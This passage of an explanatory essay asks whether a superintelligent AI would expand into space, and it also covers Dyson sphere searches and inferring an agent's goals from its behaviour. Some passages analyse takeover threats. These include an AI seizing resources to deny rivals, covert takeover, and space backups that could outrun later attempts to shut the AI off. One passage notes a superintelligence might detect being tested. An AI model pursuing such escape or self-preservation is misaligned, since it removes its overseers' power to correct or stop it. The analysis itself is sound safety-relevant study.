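Distance matters most to an agent whose parts must stay in touch. A message takes 326 million years to cross the supercluster that Sandberg and colleagues describe, and after about 120 billion years the expansion of the universe will have isolated typical clusters of galaxies from one another. Distant colonies are worth little to an agent that values knowledge only when its whole civilisation shares it, but an agent that wants to create happy minds, and values each mind separately, doesn't need to stay in contact with its colonies.

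An agent that needs contact could still expand to bring matter home. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that colonies could send back about 2,700 times the mass of a supercluster, although moving it would use up more than nine-tenths of everything within reach. This assumes the agent can use dark matter and thin gas as fuel. If it can't, it would collect about a hundredth as much.

An agent that discounts the future has less reason to seek resources that take a long time to reach. Suppose a galaxy is worth 10^32 times as much to an agent as the probes needed to reach it. If the agent discounts by 1 per cent a year, a delay of about 7,400 years makes the galaxy worth less than the probes. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so the agent would not send probes there. It would still have reason to send one to the nearest star, which would provide resources within decades, and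 its copy there would have the same reason to go on to the next star. An impatient agent may therefore spread in short hops, while a patient one would fly straight to distant galaxies. An agent might also avoid the delay by pausing itself, as it could when waiting for a colder universe.

Spreading through space in many short hops makes it harder for an AI to keep its copies loyal. Armstrong and Sandberg describe Hanson's argument that a species spreading from star to star will evolve towards colonies that expand as fast as possible and save nothing for later, because colonies that pause to conserve resources fall behind the frontier. They reply that their own design leaves little room for such evolution, because at most a few generations of copies separate any colony from the original. If each copy has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its parent's goals, 98 per cent of colonies are still loyal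 after two generations, compared with only 0.004 per cent after a thousand short hops.

Even so, 2 per cent of four billion colonies is more than 80 million. A colony might also change its goals without copying itself, since it could run for billions of years and rewrite its own code. If a colony 100 light years away reported a change of plan, the original agent's order to stop would reach it 200 years after the change. The agent would therefore have to settle any rules before launch and give the copies a way to enforce them on each other. A speaker on a show from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, similarly argues that our descendants will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so we may want to agree beforehand on what should hold for all of them.

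An AI with no use for the rest of the universe might still occupy it to keep rivals from using those resources against it. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that each side can expect the other to think this way, and that one side's defence looks like an attack to the other. Since probes take few resources to build, both sides have a reason to move first.

A compact agent has some defenses against an expanding one. Sandberg and colleagues note that it has far more material at home than an attacker can transport, and that it could threaten to destroy its resources so that an invader would gain nothing. But the attacker can call for reinforcements from an ever larger region as its message spreads, so the researchers consider staying at home risky even for an agent whose goals need few resources.

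Fear of being seen is a weaker reason to stay compact. Astronomers would probably miss a single Dyson sphere in a distant galaxy, and a probe gives off noticeable radiation only briefly, as it slows down. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that taking over the universe secretly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. A compact computer also gives off waste heat, so it could be detected too.

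### Could one exception break the rule?

Even if nearly every advanced agent prefers to stay at home, a single agent that decides to expand is enough to fill the rest of the universe. With 100 independent civilisations, each 95 per cent likely to stay at home, the chance that they all do is 0.6 per cent. A faction within a civilisation could also decide to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg give the examples of space travel enthusiasts, religious groups, people who want to spread value as widely as possible, and dissidents who want to escape.

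The objection defeats Smart's claim about all civilisations, but it has little bearing on any particular AI. If an AI is 95 per cent likely to stay at home, it will probably stay, whatever the others do. The calculation also requires the civilisations to decide independently. If the physics of computing, or something nobody has yet discovered, gave them all the same overwhelming reason to stay, their choices would be correlated and the 0.6 per cent figure would be far too low.

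Sandberg and colleagues reply that a rule can hold if somebody enforces it. A civilisation might control its own factions and prevent younger civilisations nearby from launching probes. If its territory were large enough, observers inside it would see the same restraint everywhere and might conclude that all civilisations share it.

However, enforcing the rule on this scale would require the enforcer itself to expand. It has to reach a place before it can stop anyone there from leaving, so Armstrong and Sandberg imagine it sending "police probes" to most of the universe. That would be expansion even if the probes left the galaxies as they found them. Someone could enforce the rule without leaving home only before the first launch. For example, a government or an AI that controlled every launch site on Earth could do so, though it would have no power over anyone elsewhere.

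### A compact agent with distant backups

An agent could also keep almost all its computing at home and send out a few small probes as insurance. Ivliev (2026) proposes in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that most successful expansion would look like this. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher and offers a hypothesis with rough estimates and no new data.

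Ivliev is partly answering the astronomer Sergei Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilisations might hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would reject expansion if the main motive for expanding were prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks a rational AI would still want to preserve itself and its knowledge. One accident, war or exploding star could destroy everything an AI keeps in one place.

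His probes weigh 10 kilograms and travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Launching one takes 4.5 × 10^13 joules, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather in about nine hours. At one launch a year, an agent could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years in 10,000 years, and each probe would take up to 10,000 years to arrive. Each successful probe builds only two or three more, under rules that limit further copying. Within a few million years there would be between a million and a billion outposts, most of them dormant and hard to detect.

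According to Ivliev, an agent should send backups into space if pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home, V is the value of what the agent would lose, and c is the value of the resources the probes use. He argues that c is tiny, so almost any agent that values its own long-term survival should send some.

The condition ignores the chance that a backup will fail or become a rival. Suppose V is 100 and p is 10 per cent. If the backup has an even chance of preserving what the agent cares about, it is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the copy changes its goals and does damage worth 60. The expected damage is 6, which is more than the backup is worth, so the agent should not send the probe even if launching it uses no resources. The case for backups therefore depends more on whether copies keep the agent's goals than on the resources needed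 to launch probes.

Ivliev relies on audits and built-in limits to keep copying under control. Those might work for simple archives that cannot alter themselves, but an outpost able to repair itself, mine asteroids and restart a civilisation needs much more freedom and would be harder to trust. The proposal is still a good reply to the claim that an agent must choose between computing at home and expanding, because the probes would take almost no resources away from the computers.

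### Two agents with the same technology

How much an agent needs can determine whether it expands, even when everything else is equal. Suppose two AIs can both build a Dyson sphere, run it at 300 K and launch Armstrong and Sandberg's probes. Neither discounts the future or has rivals, and both trust their copies. One wants the answer to a single mathematical question, which takes 10^55 bit erasures to find, while the other wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible.

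The sphere can erase up to 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second, so the first AI gets its answer in about two and a half years. A probe to the nearest star would take more than eight years to arrive, so the AI has no reason to launch one. It also has no further use for the sphere, unless it wants to keep checking its answer.

The AI that calculates pi can always use more energy. Launching a pair of fusion probes to another galaxy takes as much energy as the Sun puts out in 28 millionths of a second. The AI loses the digits it could have calculated with that energy but probably gains a galaxy's worth of energy, so it sends probes to every galaxy it can reach.

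Now suppose the question takes 10^65 erasures. One star would take 24 billion years to supply the energy, much longer than the Sun will shine, so the first AI needs other stars as well. It would expand until it had gathered enough energy for the answer, and until then it would behave much like the AI that calculates pi. A goal that an agent can fully achieve keeps it compact only if the resources at home are enough.

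### What would people on Earth notice first?

An AI that expands into space and one that stays compact would both begin by building the same kind of Dyson sphere. Even the easier question would take today's data centres about 10^16 years at the Landauer limit. An AI that uses only one star would seem compact to an astronomer, but it might still dismantle a planet and capture the sunlight that people depend on.

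The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so leaving a gap in the sphere to let this light through would lengthen the six-hour launch by only about 10 microseconds. An AI with even very mild goodwill towards people would therefore leave the gap, though a completely indifferent AI would have no reason to.

Hutter considers people who take no part in either kind of growth. If an AI grew inward, using a fixed amount of matter, they could live alongside it but would soon stop understanding it. For a while they might record its activity and study it in slow motion. Eventually they would be unable to tell its messages from random noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. If it grew outward, they would have to compete with it for resources, and Hutter thinks they could probably only flee, which would stop working once the AI was expanding at close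 to the speed of light.

In this account, inward growth is safer because the AI's share of matter never increases. An AI that merely prefers its computers close together could still take more matter, so people would be safe from it only if its own goals, an outside power able to resist it, or something else kept it within its share.

An expanding AI would lose only about a hundred galaxies out of four billion by waiting a century, so expansion alone would give it little reason to hurry. It could negotiate with people, or leave the Earth alone while it built its first factories elsewhere. It would be more dangerous if it expected someone to stop it. Early on, that would most likely be the people who could switch it off, or another AI they might build.

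The first launch could also make a mistake permanent. As long as all of an AI's computers were on or near the Earth, people might still be able to shut them down. But Armstrong and Sandberg note that because the universe is expanding, a fast enough probe with a head start could become impossible to catch. So even a few small backups in space, which would take almost no resources from people, could survive any later attempt to switch the AI off.

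## Can an observer tell that a signal or structure serves a purpose?

An observer who detected a possible Dyson sphere or distant computer would have to work out whether an agent made it and, if so, for what purpose.

Archaeologists can sometimes tell that people made a structure but not what it was for. Caral, in Peru, has stone structures more than 4,000 years old that people plainly built. In *Showing Off to the Universe*, Wolfram recalls asking a guide there what the puzzling ones were for. The guide almost always said they were ceremonial.

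### Complexity and simplicity

Wolfram, in *Intelligence in the Universe*, rejects complexity as a sign of intelligence because he thinks natural systems perform computations as sophisticated as those of brains. He calls this the principle of computational equivalence and extends it even to some systems with very simple rules. If he is right, the swirling clouds of a giant planet perform computations as sophisticated as a civilisation's, and an astronomer can't infer from something's complexity that someone made it.

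The principle is a conjecture, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean planning well, which is different from computing elaborately. But the warning about complexity doesn't depend on the principle. Rule 30 can be stated in two sentences and still produces an intricate pattern, so a simple natural process might produce one too.

Some artificial signals also look like noise. In his 2016 talk, Wolfram gives the example of CDMA mobile phones, which send sequences that resemble random noise to avoid interfering with one another. The radio noise of the galaxy looks much the same. Recognising a purpose also depends on what the observer already knows. Wolfram points out that someone who had never met our mathematics would be unlikely to see a meaningful purpose in a machine that produces the digits of pi.

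Simple patterns are no better as evidence of purpose. Wind can form hexagons in sand, although the philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that a regular hexagon drawn in sand could only have a rational cause. A storm around Saturn's north pole forms a much larger hexagon. The first pulsar, announced in 1968, was a spinning neutron star, the dense remnant of an exploded star. Its regular pulses raised the question at the time of whether it was a beacon.

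In 1899 the inventor Nikola Tesla picked up radio signals a little like Morse code and concluded that they came from Mars. Guglielmo Marconi, another radio pioneer, heard sounds like whale song from his yacht in the Atlantic. Wolfram attributes both to natural processes high above the Earth. Wolfram's *Natural radio emissions* describes one that begins when lightning gives out a burst of radio waves. Part of the burst can travel along the Earth's magnetic field to the other hemisphere. High frequencies travel faster than low ones, as Physics World explains, so a listener hears a falling whistle lasting a second or two.

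Wolfram asked astronauts what signs of people they could see from space. They pointed him to a straight line across the Great Salt Lake in Utah, which is a railway causeway with differently coloured algae on each side. He also found large circles in New Zealand (12 miles across), Mauritania (30 miles) and Quebec (40 miles). Only the New Zealand circle is artificial. It surrounds a volcano, but a government researcher told him that it is the border of a national park, outside which people had cut down the trees.

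In the talk, Wolfram calls this volcano Mount Erebus, which is in Antarctica. He almost certainly means Mount Taranaki, whose national park has a nearly circular border. He learned which circle was artificial by asking someone who knew its history, because he could not have told from its shape.

Even a signal that lists the prime numbers might not be evidence of purpose. Wolfram once designed a cellular automaton, which is a system of cells that follow a fixed rule, like Rule 30. It produces the primes by bouncing a small pattern back and forth. If a pulsar emitted primes, some physical process inside it might be generating them in a similar way, without anyone computing them.

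Wolfram concludes that purpose comes from history and that nothing has a purpose in the abstract. He imagines a rock beside a box in which a trillion simulated human souls live. Electrons move in elaborate ways inside both. On his account, the difference is that the activity in the box descends from human civilisation, while the activity in the rock comes from geology.

An observer who knew nothing of that history could still notice some differences. The box would need a supply of energy, and its parts might contain materials that no known geological process makes. That would be good evidence that somebody built it, but it would not show that anyone lives inside, let alone what they are doing there.

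### Is it the simplest thing that does the job?

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram proposes that an observer first assume a system serves some purpose, then check how much of what it does is irrelevant to that purpose. If the system is the simplest one that would serve the purpose, somebody may have made it for that purpose.

For example, under Rule 254 a cell becomes 1 if it or either neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the rule produces the rows 1, 111, 11111 and so on. From the same start, Rule 30 produces 1, 111, 11001, 1101111. Both patterns grow by one cell on each side at every step. If the supposed purpose is to make a uniformly growing pattern, Rule 254 is the more plausible candidate, because Rule 30 also produces an irregular arrangement of 0s and 1s that this purpose doesn't require.

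Wolfram also looked for automata that double the width of their starting pattern. A solution in the style of traditional engineering needed cells with six possible colours, and a faster one needed four. He then searched all roughly eight trillion rules with fewer than four colours and found 4,277 that work. Some of them look more like natural processes than machines.

Almost all human technology fails this test. A computer chip is far from the simplest device that could do its job, because engineers build on decades of earlier designs. Natural processes often pass it. Physicists can describe a ball rolling downhill as minimising a quantity called action, but nobody thinks someone designed the ball to do so.

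Wolfram expects more advanced technology to come closer to the minimum, so the test might suit a superintelligence's machines better than ours. But judging by some of his 4,277 rules, observers could easily mistake such machines for natural processes. Wolfram adds that computational irreducibility can make the simplest rule arbitrarily difficult to find, and that a natural process might produce it without any purpose.

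The test also requires the observer to see the mechanism, but an astronomer who receives a signal sees only what the mechanism produced. Wolfram thinks a sender could not prove that a signal has a purpose through the signal alone, even by sending the solution to a hard mathematical problem, because a mechanical search through all the possibilities would also find the solution. The search might take an enormous amount of computation, but many natural systems also perform enormous amounts of computation.

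This argument is about what nature could produce. To judge a real signal, an observer also needs to know how likely nature is to produce it.

### Which explanation makes the trace more likely?

On a rival account, the observer compares how probable the trace is under each explanation:

Odds of a maker after seeing the trace = odds before × P(trace | maker) / P(trace | nature)

Here P(trace | maker) is the probability of the trace if an agent produced it, and P(trace | nature) is its probability if no agent did. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober used it to analyse the argument that living things must have a designer. He pointed out that nobody can calculate P(trace | maker) without knowing something about what the maker would want and could do.

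The probability that a maker would produce a given trace depends on what we assume the maker wanted. It can be 1 if we assume the maker wanted exactly that trace, or 0 if we assume it wanted something else. Evidence about the maker's aims and abilities therefore has to come from somewhere other than the trace.

How strong the evidence for a maker is depends on whether the observer knew beforehand what a maker would want. About one in 1.8 billion of the rules Wolfram searched doubles its input. Suppose an observer finds one of these doubling rules at work in a distant object, and that natural processes produce rules at random. If the observer already knew that a maker would want doubling, the discovery favours a maker by 1.8 billion to one. But the observer probably thought of doubling only after seeing the rule. If a maker might equally well have wanted any of a billion different features,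 the chance that it would choose doubling is one in a billion, and the ratio drops to about 1.8 to one.

Archaeologists usually have the knowledge Sober asks for. The Antikythera mechanism is a corroded lump about 2,000 years old from a shipwreck. When it broke in two and cogs stuck out, people knew at once that somebody had made it, because humans have a history of making cogs. Knowledge of ancient astronomy then helped researchers work out its use. One of its wheels has 223 teeth, the number of months in a cycle of eclipses.

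Wolfram and Sober both make recognising a purpose depend on knowing something about makers, but only the likelihood account lets partial knowledge count. Suppose natural processes would make only one pulsar in 10^15 emit primes, and an agent that wanted attention would choose primes one time in a thousand. Observing a pulsar that emits primes would then favour an agent over natural processes by a trillion to one. Humans might well choose primes, so one in a thousand is not absurd, but it is a guess about senders who may be nothing like us.

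The same reasoning applies to arrangements of stars. Cooper's *In the search for alien life* suggests looking for six stars that share one orbit around a common point, perhaps with alternating masses. Wolfram warns against relying on simple shapes, since gravity alone puts the Trojan asteroids at the corner of an equilateral triangle with Jupiter and the Sun. The ring of six stars would be better evidence if Cooper is right that it could not form naturally.

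Cooper imagines a superintelligence building such a ring as art, but it could equally be a signal or a by-product of another project. Wolfram similarly argues that a splash of paint is almost impossible to identify as art without knowing the culture it came from.

Observers of an unfamiliar AI would have no culture to help them interpret its purposes. Their best independent knowledge of its aims might come from instrumental convergence. If almost any goal gives an agent a use for energy, astronomers can look for energy use without guessing the goal.

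### Looking for waste heat

A Dyson sphere at a few hundred kelvin would give off its waste heat mostly in the infrared, so a star inside a partial sphere would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared than other stars of its kind. Searches for this effect don't depend on the builder's motives. Steve Croft, a radio astronomer, told Cooper that astronomers can look for anomalies first and work out afterwards what the builders are doing, though they may never understand it.

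A project called G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) applied this idea to whole galaxies. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and their colleagues reported on about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's infrared satellite WISE. They looked for galaxies that emitted an unusually large share of their energy as mid-infrared light. They found none that could be converting more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat, and only 50 that could be converting more than half.

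Dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off again in the infrared, so we shouldn't count those 50 galaxies as likely civilisations. One of them, Arp 220, is the dusty product of a galaxy collision and is full of newborn stars. The survey's thresholds are also so high that an AI could enclose one star in a hundred, building a billion Dyson spheres in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, without standing out. And if the galaxy were 100 million light years away, we could not yet see anything built there in the last 100 million years.

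### Seven candidates and the galaxies behind them

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, searches for Dyson spheres around individual stars in our galaxy. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues examined about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. They combined visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite with infrared measurements from WISE and a ground-based survey. They then compared each star's brightness at different wavelengths with models of partial Dyson spheres. After they removed stars that looked young or had another likely natural explanation, seven candidates remained, labelled A to G.

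All seven are red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. In the best-fitting models, a sphere at 100 to 275 K captures 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined the seven more closely, along with three similar stars, H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original search. All ten appeared to be ordinary adult red dwarfs. This made one natural explanation, a disc of warm dust, less likely, because astronomers had never seen discs that bright around red dwarfs without signs of youth.

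The infrared light could also come from something behind the star. At the relevant wavelengths, WISE can't separate objects that are within about 6 to 12 arcseconds of each other (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A galaxy obscured by hot dust can be very bright in the mid-infrared but too faint to notice in visible light. If one lies almost directly behind a red dwarf, the two appear in WISE's images as a single star with too much infrared light.

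Such coincidences are rare for any one star, but some are likely in a search of five million. Circles with a radius of 5 arcseconds around every star would cover about 30 square degrees of sky in total, so one suitable galaxy in roughly every four square degrees would be enough for seven false alarms. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) reports that Andrew Blain estimated in 2024 that these galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates.

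The first direct evidence came from radio surveys, in which Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources close to A, B and G (*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, 2024). Red dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that strong, but galaxies with active black holes at their centres often do. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source* (2025), the same astronomers examined the source near G in more detail and confirmed that it was such a galaxy.

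Ren and colleagues then checked the other nine stars in existing images. They corrected for each star's movement across the sky, measured how far its infrared light was off-centre, and searched deeper images for hidden objects. Meanwhile, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed D and E in *Project Hephaistos* with the James Webb Space Telescope, whose infrared images are much sharper than those from WISE. The table combines the results.

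| Stars | What astronomers found |
|---|---|
| D and E | A background galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star, which gives off the excess infrared light |
| G | An active galaxy about 5 arcseconds from the star, which dominates at the longer wavelengths |
| B and C | Excess light from a point 3 to 4 arcseconds away, where deeper images show a faint object |
| A | A radio source typical of an active galaxy, in almost the same place as the star |
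| F, H and J | Marginal signs of contamination |
| I | No obvious sign of contamination |

At a wavelength of 5.6 micrometres, D's star supplies about 80 per cent of the light Webb receives from that spot. At 15 micrometres it supplies about 2 per cent, and the galaxy supplies the rest. A Dyson sphere that matched the original data could be no farther from the star than the Earth is from the Sun. From Earth it would appear less than about a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small for Webb to separate from the star.

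The check of existing images had found no obvious contamination at D, so finding none at I is only weak evidence that I is uncontaminated. Nobody has firmly established a natural explanation for F, H, I or J. But sharp images have now resolved three of the ten candidates, and in each case the excess came from a galaxy.

Astronomers also had reason to doubt the candidates before any of these checks. Suppose an astronomer expected one star in 100 million to have a Dyson sphere that the search could detect. A sample of five million stars would then contain 0.05 of them on average. If the sample also contained about seven stars that happened to line up with dusty galaxies, each candidate would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being a Dyson sphere.

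### What finding nothing rules out

The lack of confirmed Dyson spheres counts specifically against the possibility that many agents capture a large share of their stars' light and radiate it away at moderate temperatures. Even this evidence is limited. An earlier Hephaistos search looked for partial spheres out to 5,000 parsecs, but Zackrisson and colleagues call the limits it set relatively weak except for spheres that cover nearly the whole star. Young stars surrounded by dust look too similar to less complete spheres.

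The five-million-star search would miss some large spheres. If a sphere blocked all of its star's visible light, Gaia would not list the star, so the search would not consider it. A very cold sphere would be hard for WISE to detect. The 30 K shell described earlier, for example, would radiate most strongly at about 100 micrometres, while WISE's longest wavelength is 22 micrometres.

A compact computer is much harder to find. An AI using a millionth of the output of a star like the Sun would have nearly 20 million times as much power as humanity uses, and at room temperature it could erase up to 1.3 × 10^41 bits a second. If each operation erases one bit, the AI could simulate more than 8,000 human histories every second, even on Bostrom's high estimate of the computation required. Yet its waste heat would equal a millionth of the star's light, whereas the Hephaistos candidates seemed to have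 an excess of at least 7 per cent. An AI that computed reversibly, or stored its heat in insulated containers as Bennett and colleagues propose, would be even fainter.

The surveys are therefore better evidence about some goals than others. If agents that want as many digits of pi as possible were common and had long ago filled the galaxies that G-HAT observed, the survey should have found some, although it could have missed those able to turn matter directly into energy, since they might use little starlight. The survey could not distinguish a galaxy containing an agent that needs only a small computer to achieve its goal from an empty galaxy.

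### What the heat would leave unknown

If candidate D had been a real Dyson sphere, astronomers could have estimated its power from its heat. The star is at most about 3 per cent as bright as the Sun, and a sphere at 180 K would be capturing roughly a tenth of its light, or about 10^24 watts. At the Landauer limit, that is enough to erase at most 7 × 10^44 bits a second, but the sphere might not be computing at all. Zackrisson and colleagues mention several possible uses, including powering vessels, supercomputers or habitats, and sending messages between stars.

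Energy that a builder uses inside the sphere eventually becomes heat, whether it has run a processor or warmed a house. The sphere would give off less heat than the starlight it absorbs only if the builder stored some of the energy or sent it out in another form. If a sphere absorbed ten units of starlight and radiated seven as heat, the other three might be going into probes, radio beams or batteries. An astronomer would struggle to measure such a shortfall, because the sphere may absorb and radiate different amounts in different directions, and we see it from only one.

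Cooper describes a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells in which each shell computes using the waste heat of the one inside it. If the outermost shell were complete, an observer would see only that shell's heat, so the design could hide what happens inside.

The following calculation illustrates how little a Dyson sphere would reveal about its builder's final goal. Suppose an astronomer considers four kinds of AI equally likely around some star. Their respective goals are to search for proofs, calculate pi, simulate histories, and answer a single easy question. Each of the first three has an 80 per cent chance of building a Dyson sphere, and the last has a 1 per cent chance.

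If the astronomer finds a sphere, the probability that the AI is the easily satisfied one falls from 25 to 0.4 per cent. The other three remain equally likely, at about 33 per cent each. More precise heat measurements won't distinguish them if all three would build the same sphere. The astronomer would need to see something that only one of them would do.

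## Can an agent's goals be recovered from its behaviour?

An astronomer who finds a Dyson sphere can measure only what reaches the telescope. People who deal with an AI directly can also watch what it does and sometimes choose the situations in which it acts. Most research on inferring goals assumes this closer access, but some of its results limit what even an observer with a complete record of the agent's behaviour can infer.

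### Is there a goal at all?

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. An astronomer predicts a planet's orbit from its position and speed, and supposing that the planet wants to go round the Sun doesn't improve the prediction. Dennett called this way of predicting the physical stance. For an animal, it usually helps to suppose beliefs and goals, which he called the intentional stance. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. That description helps people anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes.

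Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) gives a way to calculate whether a system is better described as a device or as an agent. A device is described by a rule that gives its output for each input, and an agent by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. The paper illustrates the method with the paths of an object in a small grid world. A goal can be the better description because it can replace a very long list of behaviours. For a robot that heads for a door, a list of its moves for every possible arrangement of furniture would be enormous, but "reach the door" predicts nearly all of them.

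MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. They imagine mice that seek the cheese with every possible degree of skill and are otherwise as random as possible, and pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. Then

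Goal-directedness = average of ln p − ln(1/n)

where p is the probability that this imaginary mouse would make the move the real one made, and n is the number of possible moves. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the average of ln p is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two moves.

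A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the outcome is to be an accident. The score also depends on what the observer measures. An observer who leaves out the cheese may get a misleadingly low score. If the observer measures only the agent's own moves, any agent that acts without randomness gets the highest possible score, because it perfectly achieves the goal of making exactly those moves.

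Even a sensible choice of what to measure can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a grid world where they had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the area from one square to as many as four, the agents always went to the nearest part of it. Their behaviour therefore fitted a narrower goal, reaching just those nearest squares, better than the goal they had been given.

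*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they treat a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Predictions that depend on the observer can still be useful. For example, anyone who knows where the cheese is can use the mouse's goal to predict its next move. But a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal. The method also requires an observer to try different behaviours in the agent's environment, which an astronomer can't do with a distant star.

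### Many goals fit the same behaviour

An observer who has reason to think that an agent has a goal can try to infer that goal from the agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described all the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal, and found that there are usually a great many.

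A grid with two rows of three squares is enough to show this. A wall closes off the lower row. A robot starts in the upper left square, moves through the middle to the right, and stays there. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent. The robot scores 0 for every step it spends in the left square and 1 for every step in the right square. What scores for the middle square would be consistent with this behaviour?

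*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, shows that behaviour is optimal exactly when each move leads to a future worth at least as much as any other available move would. For the robot, staying in the right square for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the middle square scores m, arriving there is worth m + 9. The robot should continue to the right if 10 is at least m + 9, and should leave the left square if m + 9 is at least 0. Its behaviour therefore fits any score for the middle square from −9 to 1.

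The robot takes the same path at both ends of this range, whether it values the middle square as much as its destination or finds the middle so unpleasant to cross that it barely has reason to set off. A score of 0 for every square also fits the path, because every behaviour is then equally good.

### What more environments can settle

An observer who can change the grid can narrow the range. If the observer removes the wall, the robot can also reach the right square through the lower row, whose squares all score 0. This detour takes four steps instead of two and is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, while the direct route is worth 0.9m + 8.1. A robot that takes the detour must therefore score the middle square at −1.7 or less, and one that goes straight ahead must score it at −1.7 or more. Longer or shorter detours would narrow the range further.

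Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh generalised this in 2016. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) report in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that Amin and Singh distinguished two kinds of ambiguity. The first arises because adding the same number to every score, or doubling every score, never changes what the agent should do, so no experiment can detect the difference and nobody needs to. An observer can remove the second kind by watching the agent behave optimally in a large enough set of environments, covering every way actions could lead from state to state.

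In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found a less demanding way to resolve the ambiguity for agents that choose partly at random, under a particular rule that favours better actions. An observer can do this by watching them pursue the same reward with two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. The randomness helps because it reveals how much better one action is than another, whereas an agent that always picks the best action reveals only which one is best.

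*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) questions whether Amin and Singh's conditions hold for agents built on language models. The agent would have to maximise its reward perfectly, including in every new environment, and the observer would have to be able to design those environments. A developer can build some test environments for an existing AI, but nobody could build one for an AI around another star, and a superintelligence might recognise that it was being tested.

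### Is it a goal or a mistake?

These results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. The robot that walks to the right-hand square might value that square and plan perfectly, or it might value being anywhere else and do the worst possible thing at every step.

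For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. Even someone who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation therefore can't rule out any goal without assuming something about how the agent plans.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. The table gives three explanations that fit any behaviour.

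| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |

None of these three explanations helps us understand the agent, but each is close to the shortest possible. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three add only a few lines of code to that information.

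A sensible account of a person's goals and errors has to include much more detail than the useless explanations do, so Occam's razor favours the useless ones. In one experiment, for example, people offered different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. An account that treats this as a bias must specify how strong the bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Occam's razor also can't separate a sensible account from its opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and plans in reverse, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program.

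The argument about opposites is the more secure of the two because it requires only a programming language in which a short program can reverse a planner and a reward function. The other argument, that sensible accounts must be long, rests on a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people and cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple formula for rationality.

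People still judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to reach them. These assumptions could easily fail for a machine with a very different mind. But a superintelligence would presumably make few mistakes, so an observer who knew that an agent was superintelligent could assume that it planned well. That would leave the ambiguity in the grid, which is much smaller.

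Today's agents do make systematic mistakes. Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square. In one version it had to pick up a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 per cent went towards the key. An observer who didn't know the instructions could explain these runs by concluding either that the model valued keys a little or that it wanted only the goal square but habitually treated keys as useful.

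Lack of ability causes a similar confusion. The same model made more wrong moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. An observer who saw only its failures on the hardest grids might conclude that it was not trying to reach the goal square.

### How much does gathering computers reveal?

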